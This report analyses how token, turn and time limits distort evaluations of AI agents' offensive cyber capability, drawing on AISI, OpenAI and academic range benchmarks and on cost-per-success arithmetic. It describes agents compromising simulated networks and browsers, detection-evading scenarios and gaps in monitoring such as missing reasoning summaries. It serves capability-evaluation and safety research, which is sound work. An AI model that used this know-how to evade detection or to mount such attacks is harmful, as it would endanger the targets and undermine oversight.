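*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes an agent that doesn't use summaries. The agent labels each stretch of its work as exploration or action, and a fixed rule deletes the parts that are easiest to recover. In one session, it completed 89 tasks in a row over 80 million tokens and was not measurably less accurate than when each task had its own session. A very long session therefore need not make an agent less accurate. But because these tasks could also be done separately, the agent never had to carry a finding from one to the next, as it would in a network intrusion.

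## What a capped budget hides

Compaction lets a run continue past the context window, but not past the evaluator's token cap. A pass rate counts a run stopped by the cap as a failure, the same as a run that went wrong. The cap therefore distorts scores most on the longest tasks, since short tasks usually finish well under it.

### Tokens against human time

The longer a task would take a skilled human, the more tokens even the most efficient agent has needed to complete it. In July 2026, AISI fitted this relationship to its 78 capture-the-flag tasks and to 211 software tasks from METR, which 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025 had attempted. In both sets, tokens rise as a power of human time, with a fitted exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a human twice as long needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Because AISI counted only the successful run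 that used the fewest tokens on each task, the trend probably reflects the work in the tasks and not just tokens that agents waste.

Suppose a one-hour task takes 3 million tokens (AISI says only that such tasks take millions). A 20-hour task would then take between about 24 million (3 × 20^0.7) and 60 million (3 × 20) tokens. Any agent working at this rate would fail the task under a 10-million-token cap, however skilled it was. The table gives the longest task that fits under each cap on the same assumption.

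| Token cap | Exponent 1.0 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 50 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 10 million | 3.3 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 50 million | 17 hours | 56 hours |
| 100 million | 33 hours | 150 hours |

Models have needed at least 30 million tokens to finish The Last Ones, a 20-hour task, which is within the 24 to 60 million that the assumed rate implies. This supports the rate only loosely, because it is a single task. Models can still complete part of the task on smaller budgets. AISI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps at 10 million tokens, and that going from 10 million to 100 million raised progress by up to 59 per cent. An increase of that size would take Opus 4.6 to 15.6 steps, close to the 16 it averaged at 100 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have placed the model about a third of the way through the task instead of halfway.

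#### How far to trust the relationship

AISI puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and week-long work at billions. These round figures rise faster than its fitted exponent implies. With an exponent of 1, a 40-hour week takes 40 times as many tokens as an hour, so even 9 million tokens for the hour would give only 360 million for the week. The round figures are best taken as orders of magnitude. On MirrorCode, a test by the research organisation Epoch in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model did use up to 1 billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

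The data may also understate how many tokens long tasks need. The analysis includes only tasks that some agent solved, and agents can't solve a task that needs more tokens than their cap allows. If AISI drew its minimum token counts for cyber tasks from runs capped at 50 million tokens, as in its other work on this suite, the tasks that need the most tokens are missing and the fitted exponent is probably too low.

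Over a narrow range of task lengths, human time is a poor predictor of token use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared token use on 500 software tasks from SWE-bench with experts' ratings of how long each would take. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was only 0.32. About 7 per cent of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour, and 11 per cent of those rated over an hour used fewer than the average 15-minute task. This is compatible with AISI's result, because AISI's tasks run from minutes to many hours, and a trend that is clear over that range can disappear among tasks that differ by a factor of four or so. But an evaluator can't use a single task's human time to work out how many tokens it will need.

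Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* interprets this pattern differently. It argues that when an AI's token use grows in proportion to the hours a person would need, its cost stays a constant fraction of the human cost. On this view, the extra tokens reflect a larger task, and it is misleading to attribute the result to using more compute. That description fits only once returns level off and each further gain takes ever more tokens.

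The Last Ones appears to be on the cheap part of the curve. At AISI's cost of $85 per 100 million tokens, the 30-million-token minimum costs about $26, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time. If Redwood is right, capping runs on this range at 10 million tokens is like giving a person a few hours for a job that takes two and a half days and then reporting that they can't do it.

### Rerunning the same model with more time

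An evaluator can run the same model again under a larger limit to tell whether it failed because it was cut off or because it lacked the ability. Two studies outside network intrusion did this and got different answers.

*AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether an agent can write training tasks of the right difficulty for another model. Scores were low with 45 minutes per task, so the researchers reran one agent, Kimi K3, on the same 24 tasks with 180 minutes each. Its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The gain came mainly from setting the difficulty correctly, which an agent can do only by running the other model on a draft and adjusting it based on the pass rate, and 45 minutes was too short for that. The longer limit also changed which of the benchmark's three groups of tasks scored highest, so the short limit had given a misleading picture of the agent's strengths. The two set-ups differed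 in some other respects, but time probably explains most of the gain because the score nearly tripled.

*CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find weaknesses in cryptographic schemes, concludes that extra time let Claude Mythos 5 build and run attacks but did not give it new cryptanalytic ability. The researchers gave the model sixteen hours per task instead of two. Its wins on the first tier rose from 42 to 47 of 49, and other gains were concentrated in deliberately weakened versions of schemes. The model also broke nine more of the original schemes in the second tier, but mostly through implementation faults. Many of the tasks it still failed were beyond any practical budget.

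So the two-hour limit had hidden a few successes, but not an ability to break sound cryptography. A single network intrusion test could involve failures from both lack of time and lack of ability, because a range has many routine steps that take time and may include one that the model cannot do at all.

Rescoring finished runs at lower caps shows what a smaller budget would have hidden, but not what a larger one would reveal. On the security benchmark Cybench, *Beyond Success Rate* found almost no difference between budgets for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but warns against concluding that the model could not use a larger budget. The original runs had a low cap, so they contained few long attempts to analyse.

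### Time horizons at two budgets

A cap that is too low for long tasks also distorts the trend from one model to the next. At the assumed rate of 3 million tokens an hour, with an exponent of 1, a 2.5-million-token cap prevents any model from finishing a task longer than 50 minutes. If an older model has enough skill for 25-minute tasks and a newer one for 200-minute tasks, the true horizon has doubled three times. The evaluator would measure the older model correctly but put the newer one at 50 minutes, a quarter of its true horizon, and so see only one doubling. If later models improved only in the length of task they had the skill for, the measured trend would go flat.

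The distortion is milder in practice because newer models also use fewer tokens. To estimate an 80 per cent time horizon at each token budget, AISI counted a run as a success only if the agent succeeded within that budget, then fitted a curve to success against human time.

Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the frontier horizon sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. That is 2.8 doublings, equivalent to 13 months of progress at AISI's earlier estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months.

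The sevenfold difference also shows that tokens were not the only limit. If the power law were the whole explanation, a budget 20 times as large would allow tasks 20 to 72 times as long. Either the models also failed long tasks for reasons that more tokens didn't fix, or the suite, whose longest task takes 12 hours, was too short to show the full gain.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* reports a similar result from a separate estimate by Lyptus Research, which put GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon at 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. These horizons are for a 50 per cent success rate, so they are not comparable with AISI's hour for hour. Five times the budget made the horizon 3.4 times as long, equal to about 10 months of progress at the 5.7-month doubling time that Lyptus found for models since 2024.

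#### What happens to the 4.7 months

The 4.7-month estimate covers models released between late 2024 and February 2026, all tested with 2.5 million tokens per task. Because the trend for more recent models is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens, AISI concludes that the doubling rate depends partly on the budget.

The 4.7-month figure still describes how fast models improved at 2.5 million tokens, but it probably understates how fast they improved with a budget large enough for the longer tasks. The 60 per cent figure can't be used to correct it, because it compares two budgets over a different set of models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were far above the old trend even under the old cap. A larger budget would also probably change the early part of the trend less than the recent part, because the older models gained less from extra tokens.

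When AISI published the 4.7-month figure, it noted that METR's software results implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. This agreement supports AISI's figure less than it seems to, because the two organizations used different token budgets as well as different tasks. METR has given recent models budgets of 8 million to 32 million tokens. Its scores changed little above 5 million tokens, so its trend may depend less on the budget than AISI's does.

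### What the cap did not hide

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on AISI's six longest tasks, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, which is the best evidence against blaming the cap. At the assumed rate of 3 million tokens for the first hour, an eight-hour task would take 13 million to 24 million tokens. That rate is clearly too high for these models, since they needed less than a fifth of that total.

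As models become more efficient, they can complete tasks that take humans longer under the same token cap. On this suite, the 2.5-million-token cap hid little of what the two strongest models could do on long tasks. It hid the most about models that could solve long tasks but needed many tokens to do so.

The strong results on the longest tasks are hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of only 2 hours at the same budget. This may be partly because AISI fits its estimates to the whole suite, so failures on shorter tasks lower them. AISI also used a penalised fit, which avoids extreme estimates. The 2 hours may also be a point on the fitted trend, which an individual model can exceed.

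The cap keeps results comparable over time and makes the test harder, which keeps scores within a measurable range. Without it, AISI says, the newest models succeed so often that their horizons can't be calculated. The capped test therefore measures how much a model can do with 2.5 million tokens, which is a legitimate thing to measure but differs from how much the model can do without the cap.

Tests with a small fixed budget can still show progress. AISI reports that at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, even though the cap was far too small for any model to finish. On some benchmarks outside security, such as HealthBench, a larger budget would have added almost nothing.

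### Time limits in academic range tests

University researchers have published two large range tests, both with shorter limits than AISI's. *AgentCyberRange* gave agents 500 steps and two hours on each of eight simulated networks. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced RangeBench, a much larger set of networks on which agents had 300 turns and one hour. Both varied how much information agents received, from little more than an entry address to a list of the weak points.

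| | AgentCyberRange | RangeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Limits per run | 500 steps, 2 hours | 300 turns, 1 hour |
| Networks | 8 | 1,148, from 287 attack paths |
| Runs of each test | 3 | 1 |
| What counts | Progress machine by machine | The last of three linked objectives |
| Best score, least information | 31.7% (GPT-5.5) | 15.4% (Kimi K3) |
| Best score, most information | 46.3% (GPT-5.5) | 55.7% (Kimi K3) |

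The scores measure different things, so the table can't show which test is harder. The failures also have different causes. In RangeBench, a run counts as a failure if the model refuses the task, stops early or uses up its budget.

#### RangeBench

The one-hour limit, not the 300-turn limit, ended long runs on RangeBench. Dividing each model's median running time by its median number of tool calls gives about 19 seconds per call for all four models. At that pace, an hour allows fewer than 190 calls, and 300 calls would take more than an hour and a half, so raising only the turn limit would have made no difference.

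On the largest networks, with about 50 visible machines, the median run lasted 60 minutes for GLM-5.2 and 64 for DeepSeek V4 Pro (elapsed time can include some overhead beyond the one-hour limit). Around half of their runs must have used nearly all the time available. Adding machines gives the models more to search but does not change the path to the goal. Compared with the smallest networks, success fell by about 10 points for both models while running time rose by more than 70 per cent, as one would expect if the time limit were cutting off runs that would have succeeded.

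But GPT-5.6 Luna's results don't fit that explanation. Its median run on the largest networks ended after 35 minutes, yet its success rate still fell by 9.8 points, from 29.0 to 19.2 per cent. Since most of Luna's runs had time left, the extra machines probably hurt it in some other way, perhaps by leading it to give up. The same effect could also explain part of the drop for the models that did run out of time.

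A similar doubt applies to the main finding of Jiang and colleagues, that 24.5 to 47.0 per cent of the runs that took over the first machine failed to complete the path. They interpret this as a gap between gaining a foothold and sustaining an attack. Later steps also start with less time left, so a one-hour limit would produce some gap even for an agent that was equally good at every step. Yet Luna, the model that used the least time, had the largest gap, at 47.0 per cent. Jiang and colleagues say their test cannot separate harder later steps from trouble keeping track of a long attack. To do that, they would need runs that start from the same foothold, preferably with a fresh hour.

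Jiang and colleagues ran a small direct test of the budget while building the benchmark. To confirm that each network was solvable, they had an agent attack it with working instructions for every step. In 77 cases the agent failed because of how it carried out the attack. Another 100 turns turned 14 of these failures (about 18 per cent) into successes, so at least some runs had stopped too early. A retry with a diagnosis of what had gone wrong recovered 31, about twice as many. Agents in the actual test had no such instructions, so these proportions may not apply to them.

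#### AgentCyberRange

Average run times in *AgentCyberRange* ranged from 81 to 111 minutes when agents had the least information, against a limit of 120. GLM-5.1 had the longest average, which is possible only if more than half of its runs lasted over 100 minutes. GPT-5.5's average of 85 minutes could reflect either many runs hitting the limit or few. The benchmark's software records whether each run timed out, and a count of those timeouts would settle the question.

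The researchers' analysis of failed runs suggests a lack of skill more than a lack of time. Agents spent many steps on machines that had no weakness, and after taking over one server they failed to search it for the information that led to the next. More time might make up for the wasted steps, but it would help less with the missed information unless the agent went back to look for it. PentestGPT-V2, a specialised security agent, failed the same cases under the same budget.

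More detailed hints raised GPT-5.5's score from 31.7 to 46.3 per cent with the limits unchanged, and shortened its average run by 10 minutes. This does not show whether the original failures came from a lack of skill or a lack of time, because a hint supplies missing knowledge and also saves the steps to find it. A network map alone, which should save some searching, raised the score by less than one point, so missing knowledge is somewhat more likely than missing time to explain the failures.

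The models are also hard to compare because each ran in its own developer's scaffold where one existed. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that extending the time limit on Terminal-Bench closed most of the gap between the Codex and Terminus-2 scaffolds, and it calls any fixed budget "an arbitrary operating point". GPT-5.5 ran in Codex and GLM-5.1 in Claude Code, so some of the difference between their scores could come from how quickly each scaffold works.

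The published failure rates are good evidence of what these agents do within one or two hours and of which conditions make the tasks harder, but they don't establish an upper limit on what the agents could do. *AgentCyberRange* concludes that current systems are not yet reliable end-to-end attackers, though it acknowledges that longer budgets may raise success rates. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so with a two-hour limit AISI would have recorded 12 failures in 12 runs.

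## Which budget a safety test should use

A test with a two-hour limit measures what GPT-6.2 Astra can do in two hours, but its result would mislead anyone deciding whether the model is dangerous. Some people favour large budgets because they want safety tests to show the most a model can do. Others favour caps because long runs are expensive, models need to be compared fairly, and a real attacker would face limits too.

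### The case for large budgets

AISI argues that policymakers and developers need accurate estimates of a model's ceiling instead of its score at one fixed budget. Suppose a developer planned to introduce stronger safeguards once a model scored 20 per cent. The model in AISI's example scores 5 per cent at 2 million tokens and 30 per cent at 50 million. If its score rises by the same amount each time the budget doubles, it reaches 20 per cent at about 14 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million would therefore not trigger the safeguards, but one capped at 20 million would.

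Some safety decisions depend on ruling a capability out, and failures under a tight budget are poor grounds for doing so. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses for severe risks. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two conditions for the next level, "Critical", and a model needs to meet only one. It must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Neither condition mentions tokens, hours or money. Read literally, the conditions apply equally to a model that needs a week and a billion tokens and one that needs an afternoon, which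 supports using large budgets in the tests behind the decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the cyber tests that inform the Critical assessment separately from those that are only informational, so a developer could reserve the largest budgets for the first group.

However, even large budgets rarely show the most a model can do. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound and names longer runs among the things that could reveal more capability. According to *Section 3*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model's performance also kept rising with the token limit. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", although both Astra models solved the range in every completed run. A larger budget therefore raises the lower bound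 on a model's capability, and evaluators have to decide how much that increase is worth.

### What a large test costs

A single long run is cheap. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 on average, and Irregular's 1,000-turn runs cost up to $20 on medium and most hard challenges, with a few near $100.

Testing is expensive because it requires many tasks and several attempts at each. AISI's full capture-the-flag suite has 96 tasks. At $10 a run, five attempts at each task cost $4,800 per model, or $48,000 for a comparison of ten models. Ranges have only one task but need many repeats. Forty full-length runs of The Last Ones, enough to detect a large difference between two models, would cost about $3,400 per model at AISI's price for Claude Opus.

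Those sums are small for a government or a company deciding whether to release a frontier model, so cost is a weak reason for them to set low caps. It is a stronger reason for university researchers. At $10 a run, RangeBench, the academic benchmark of 1,148 simulated networks, would cost about $11,500 per model with one attempt at each network and $57,000 with five. Its one-hour limit and single attempt per network made such a broad test more affordable.

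Long runs also occupy equipment. Forty runs of 40 hours each take more than two months on one copy of a simulated network, or two days on 40 copies. AISI expects that test environments will need to support stable sessions of this length. But building a range takes much longer than running it. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post. An evaluator who cuts the runs short to save a few thousand dollars wastes much of that work.

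### Cost per success

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It estimates how much someone should expect to spend to complete a task once.

Suppose an evaluator makes 20 attempts at a hard task and pays 20 cents per million tokens. Ten attempts succeed, after 4, 7, 8, 9, 12, 14, 16, 18, 30 and 45 million tokens, and the other ten never do. If each attempt is capped at 10 million tokens, four succeed and use 28 million tokens in total, while the other 16 use 10 million each. The total is 188 million tokens, or $37.60, so each success costs $9.40. The table repeats the calculation for other caps.

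| Token cap | Successes in 20 runs | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 0 | $10.00 | No successes |
| 5 million | 1 | $19.80 | $19.80 |
| 10 million | 4 | $37.60 | $9.40 |
| 20 million | 8 | $65.60 | $8.20 |
| 50 million | 10 | $132.60 | $13.26 |
| 100 million | 10 | $232.60 | $23.26 |

The cost per success falls and then rises as the cap increases. At small caps, the evaluator pays for runs that end before the agent can finish the work. At large caps, most of the extra money goes to runs that will never succeed. AISI and Irregular found this U-shaped curve on subsets of their difficult challenges. They had expected the cost to rise at large caps because some runs contain a fatal error, follow a fruitless path or reach a problem the model cannot solve with any amount of computing.

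If a model had the same chance of success with every token it used, the average number of tokens per success would be the same at every cap, and the curve would be flat. At a 2 per cent chance per million tokens, a success would take 50 million tokens on average, whether the evaluator used long runs or short ones. A U-shaped curve is therefore evidence that the task needs some minimum amount of work and that runs eventually stop being productive.

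AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, to get a good estimate of capability without overspending. An attacker with many possible targets might stop at that budget, but it can understate what a model can do, so an evaluator trying to rule out a capability should test larger ones. In the example, cost per success is lowest at a cap of 20 million tokens, where the model succeeds in 40 per cent of runs. Raising the cap to 50 million increases the success rate to 50 per cent, and each extra success costs $33.50.

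The best cap for short tasks also doesn't suit a long one. On The Last Ones, a 20-million-token cap would have cost money without producing a finish, because finishing takes at least 30 million tokens. Even at 100 million tokens, ten full-length runs of Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $850 without a finish. Its true success rate could still be as high as 31 per cent, so the average cost per finish would be at least about $275, with no upper limit if the model can never finish.

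Published figures should also define clearly what counts as a cost. OpenAI reports Irregular's estimate that GPT-6 Astra's cost per successful solution was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same token prices, but it doesn't say whether the estimate includes failed runs. In the example, the successful runs alone cost $3.26 each, but counting the failures brings the cost per success to $13.26 at the 50-million cap.

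### Whether comparability requires a low cap

A constant token cap keeps AISI's time horizons comparable from year to year, but an evaluator can usually run every model to 50 million tokens and get its score at 2.5 million from the same runs. Comparability is therefore a good reason to keep reporting scores at the old cap of 2.5 million, but a weak reason to stop the runs there.

An equal limit can also make a comparison less fair. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 recent flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 39.0 per cent and Sol 5.5 per cent. According to a footnote, Sol's score is an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and Sol reached 11.5 per cent at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. With that higher score for Sol, Astra's score is about 3.4 times Sol's instead of about seven times.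 OpenAI doesn't say whether the turn limit also held Astra back.

On another benchmark, ExploitGym, OpenAI lifted a six-hour limit for both models and says this made little difference because the models were fast enough. Evaluators can't tell in advance which limits matter, so they should count how many runs each limit ends. If no runs reach a limit, it does no harm, but if a third of one model's runs reach it, the comparison needs a second set of runs with a higher limit.

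### Matching the cap to a real attacker

The most principled argument for budget caps is that a test should reflect what a real attacker could spend and how long they could go unnoticed. A capability that costs a million dollars per use, or takes a month of conspicuous activity, is less dangerous than one that is cheap and quick.

The argument about spending doesn't justify the caps that evaluators have used. A full-length Opus run of The Last Ones cost $85, which an individual could afford, and a billion tokens at the same rate cost $850. OpenAI's threat scenarios include both small operations and well-resourced actors, and a cap that is realistic for a small criminal group would be far too low for a state. An evaluator who wanted to match an attacker's spending would have to match the richest attacker in the scenario, which would usually require a larger budget than any published test has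 used.

The risk of detection is a better reason to doubt results from long runs, since the ranges have no security staff. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating Zero Energy as proof that a model could evade a capable security team. An agent that spends 15 hours retrying failed steps might be caught after one hour on a monitored network.

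A token or time cap represents that risk poorly because detection depends on what the agent does to the network. An agent can use millions of tokens studying data it has already collected without touching another machine, or set off many alarms in ten minutes. It can also do some of the work where no victim could notice. In a laboratory test described by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra successfully attacked a widely used browser, taking 29 hours against a version that lacked some of the usual protections and another 12 hours against the official release. A time limit based on how long an intruder can stay hidden would have wrongly cut off this kind of preparation.

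Evaluators can test detection directly instead. One of OpenAI's cyber range scenarios temporarily locks the agent out if it triggers too many defences at once. GPT-5.3-Codex failed all 16 attempts after OpenAI closed an unintended route through the scenario. OpenAI also measures how consistently a model succeeds on a benchmark of web application flaws, partly because repeated attempts cost money and can expose an attacker. Tests like these could allow a large token budget and still penalise an agent for activity likely to expose it.

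### Falling prices and open-weight models

Many more people may soon be able to afford a budget that only a well-funded group can afford today, because token prices can fall quickly. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, costs $8 per million tokens of new input and $40 per million tokens of output, 20 per cent less than GPT-6 Astra, while the price of cached input, text that the model has already processed, fell by 60 per cent to $0.40.

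The cached price matters most for long runs, since an agent rereads its history at every turn. The hypothetical agent described earlier reads about 74,000 cached tokens per turn, adds about 1,000 new ones and writes 300. A turn costs about 9.9 cents at GPT-6 Astra's prices and 5 cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's, ignoring any charge for storing the cache. The cost of a 50-million-token run therefore fell by half, from about $66 to $33, while the headline price fell by a fifth.

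Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, can be cheaper still. In July 2026, AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models. The costs are for a 100-million-token range run at each developer's advertised prices.

| Model | Cost of a range run | Closest match on short tasks | Progress on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | About $85 | – | – |
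| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | Claude Opus 4.6 | As far as Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI did not use the developers' own services for the open models, so the real costs may differ.

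AISI estimates that the open models trailed comparable closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A long run that is expensive on the newest closed model may therefore be affordable within a year on an open one, which the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw. AISI warns that the lag may not hold after the large jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Even so, evaluators who want a realistic cap should consider what a run is likely to cost over the next year as well as on the day of the test.

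Price differences also complicate comparisons at equal token caps. The $85 that pays for one Opus run would buy about 7 billion DeepSeek V4-Pro tokens, enough for 71 runs. AISI's test, capped at 100 million tokens, therefore doesn't show what DeepSeek could do for the same money. The extra tokens may not have helped much, because DeepSeek was already behind Sonnet 4.5 on the range and weaker agents often waste larger budgets. An evaluator concerned about cheap attacks would need to test this, for instance by plotting scores against dollars as well as tokens.

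### Remedies

AISI recommends reporting a capability curve whenever performance may still be rising. It already follows some of its recommendations and is still developing others.

| Remedy | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Plot scores against the token budget | AISI does this, and OpenAI does it for some cyber tests |
| Test at several budgets, with very large ones for the hardest tasks | AISI does this |
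| Report reach and reliability at each budget | AISI does this |
| Find a "minimum informative budget" for each test | AISI is developing a method |
| Forecast results at large budgets from cheaper runs | AISI is developing methods |
| Publish limits on tokens, turns, time and money | AISI and Irregular recommend it, but practice is inconsistent |
| Give outside testers enough time and the developer's scaffold | Partly in place |

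Reporting results as a curve or at several budgets adds little cost once an evaluator has paid for the longest runs. Evaluators can also save money by testing in stages. If a model consistently succeeds at a task on a small budget, a larger one will add little, and the evaluator can spend the money on tasks the model failed.

#### Minimum informative budgets

A minimum informative budget is the smallest one that shows how far a model can get. AISI looks for it by checking whether larger budgets still get the model further. A failure beyond that point is better evidence that the model lacks the ability than a failure at a budget where the model is still improving with more.

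The main danger is a false plateau. Suppose four tasks become solvable only between 25 and 50 million tokens, and the model then solves each in 20 per cent of runs. If the evaluator runs each task five times and needs two successes to count it as reached, there is about a 30 per cent chance of missing all four and wrongly concluding that 25 million tokens was enough. Running each task more times reduces this risk, as does testing budgets well past the apparent plateau.

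The right budget also depends on the model and the task. Newer models gained more from extra tokens on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, so a budget large enough for one generation may be too small for the next. Evaluators will have to repeat the check for each new model, which reduces the saving.

#### Forecasts from cheaper runs

When scores rise by the same amount with each doubling of the token budget, an evaluator can extend the trend to larger budgets. In AISI's example, the model would score about 17.5 per cent at 10 million tokens and, 2.3 doublings later, 30 per cent at 50 million. If the measured slope is off by one point per doubling, the forecast will be off by about 2.3 points. That could be accurate enough for many decisions, provided the trend continues.

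Forecasts work much less well for a single long task. No model so far would finish The Last Ones in a 10-million-token run, so the number of finishes would not show whether a model needs 30 million tokens or can never finish. The number of steps completed would be more informative, but a model can advance steadily and then stall, as GLM-5.2 did after step 11. For ranges, short runs can help an evaluator decide which models need a full-length test, but they can't replace one.

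### What developers disclose

Readers can judge a budget only if the evaluator states it. The table shows what OpenAI disclosed about limits in selected cyber tests in the main text of its February and September 2026 system cards. OpenAI disclosed the least there about the two multi-stage tests, its own cyber ranges and Irregular's long scenarios.

| Test | Tokens | Turns | Hours | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
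| OpenAI's cyber ranges, February | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Irregular's short challenges, February | Not stated | 1,000 | Not stated | Compaction every 100,000 tokens |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, September | Capped, with results by output tokens | Not stated | No cap | Not stated |
| OpenAI's browser and operating system tests, September | Not stated | Not stated | Successes took 29, 12 and 12 hours | Not stated |
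| Irregular's long scenarios, September | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI's curves are also hard to compare with AISI's because OpenAI counts only output tokens, which makes a 250-fold difference for the hypothetical agent. On SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code, OpenAI does count the tokens from all four attempts when it reports the best of four.

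Running time is a poor guide to token use when agents work in parallel. In the browser and operating system tests, GPT-6 Astra could use up to 64 subagents, copies of the model that work on parts of the task. If all 64 had worked for 29 hours at the hypothetical agent's pace, they would have used about 17 billion tokens. The real figure could be far lower, so the running time alone isn't enough to tell whether the budget was ordinary or enormous.

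Missing details also make it harder to explain conflicting results. OpenAI's launch announcement in September reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0 per cent on the test of recent Chrome flaws. In November, according to Infobae, OpenAI reported a score of 31.5 per cent for the same model on what appears to be the same test. The September figure was the model's best score at any reasoning setting, so a different setting could explain the gap, as could a change in the limits or the scoring.

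### Outside testers

Independent testers need a realistic set-up as well as a large budget. In November 2025 Irregular lacked the time to make full use of compaction, but by February 2026 it had both compaction and OpenAI's scaffold. OpenAI reports that in the February tests Irregular also resumed runs in which the agent gave up or asked for hints, so fewer failures came from the agent stopping early.

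Testing time was still short in September. OpenAI reports that AISI could not complete its planned tests of how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra as an agent, and that the limited time reduced the depth of its analysis. AISI also found that up to 80 per cent of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyber runs. Without these summaries, testers have less evidence of whether the model failed because it needed more time or because it was following a bad idea.

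Access to the current scaffold also matters because developers keep changing how their agents handle memory. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows, instead of relying on a single summary. OpenAI planned to make this the default within weeks. A test that used ordinary compaction, even with an unlimited token budget, would have evaluated a different memory system from the one users were about to get.
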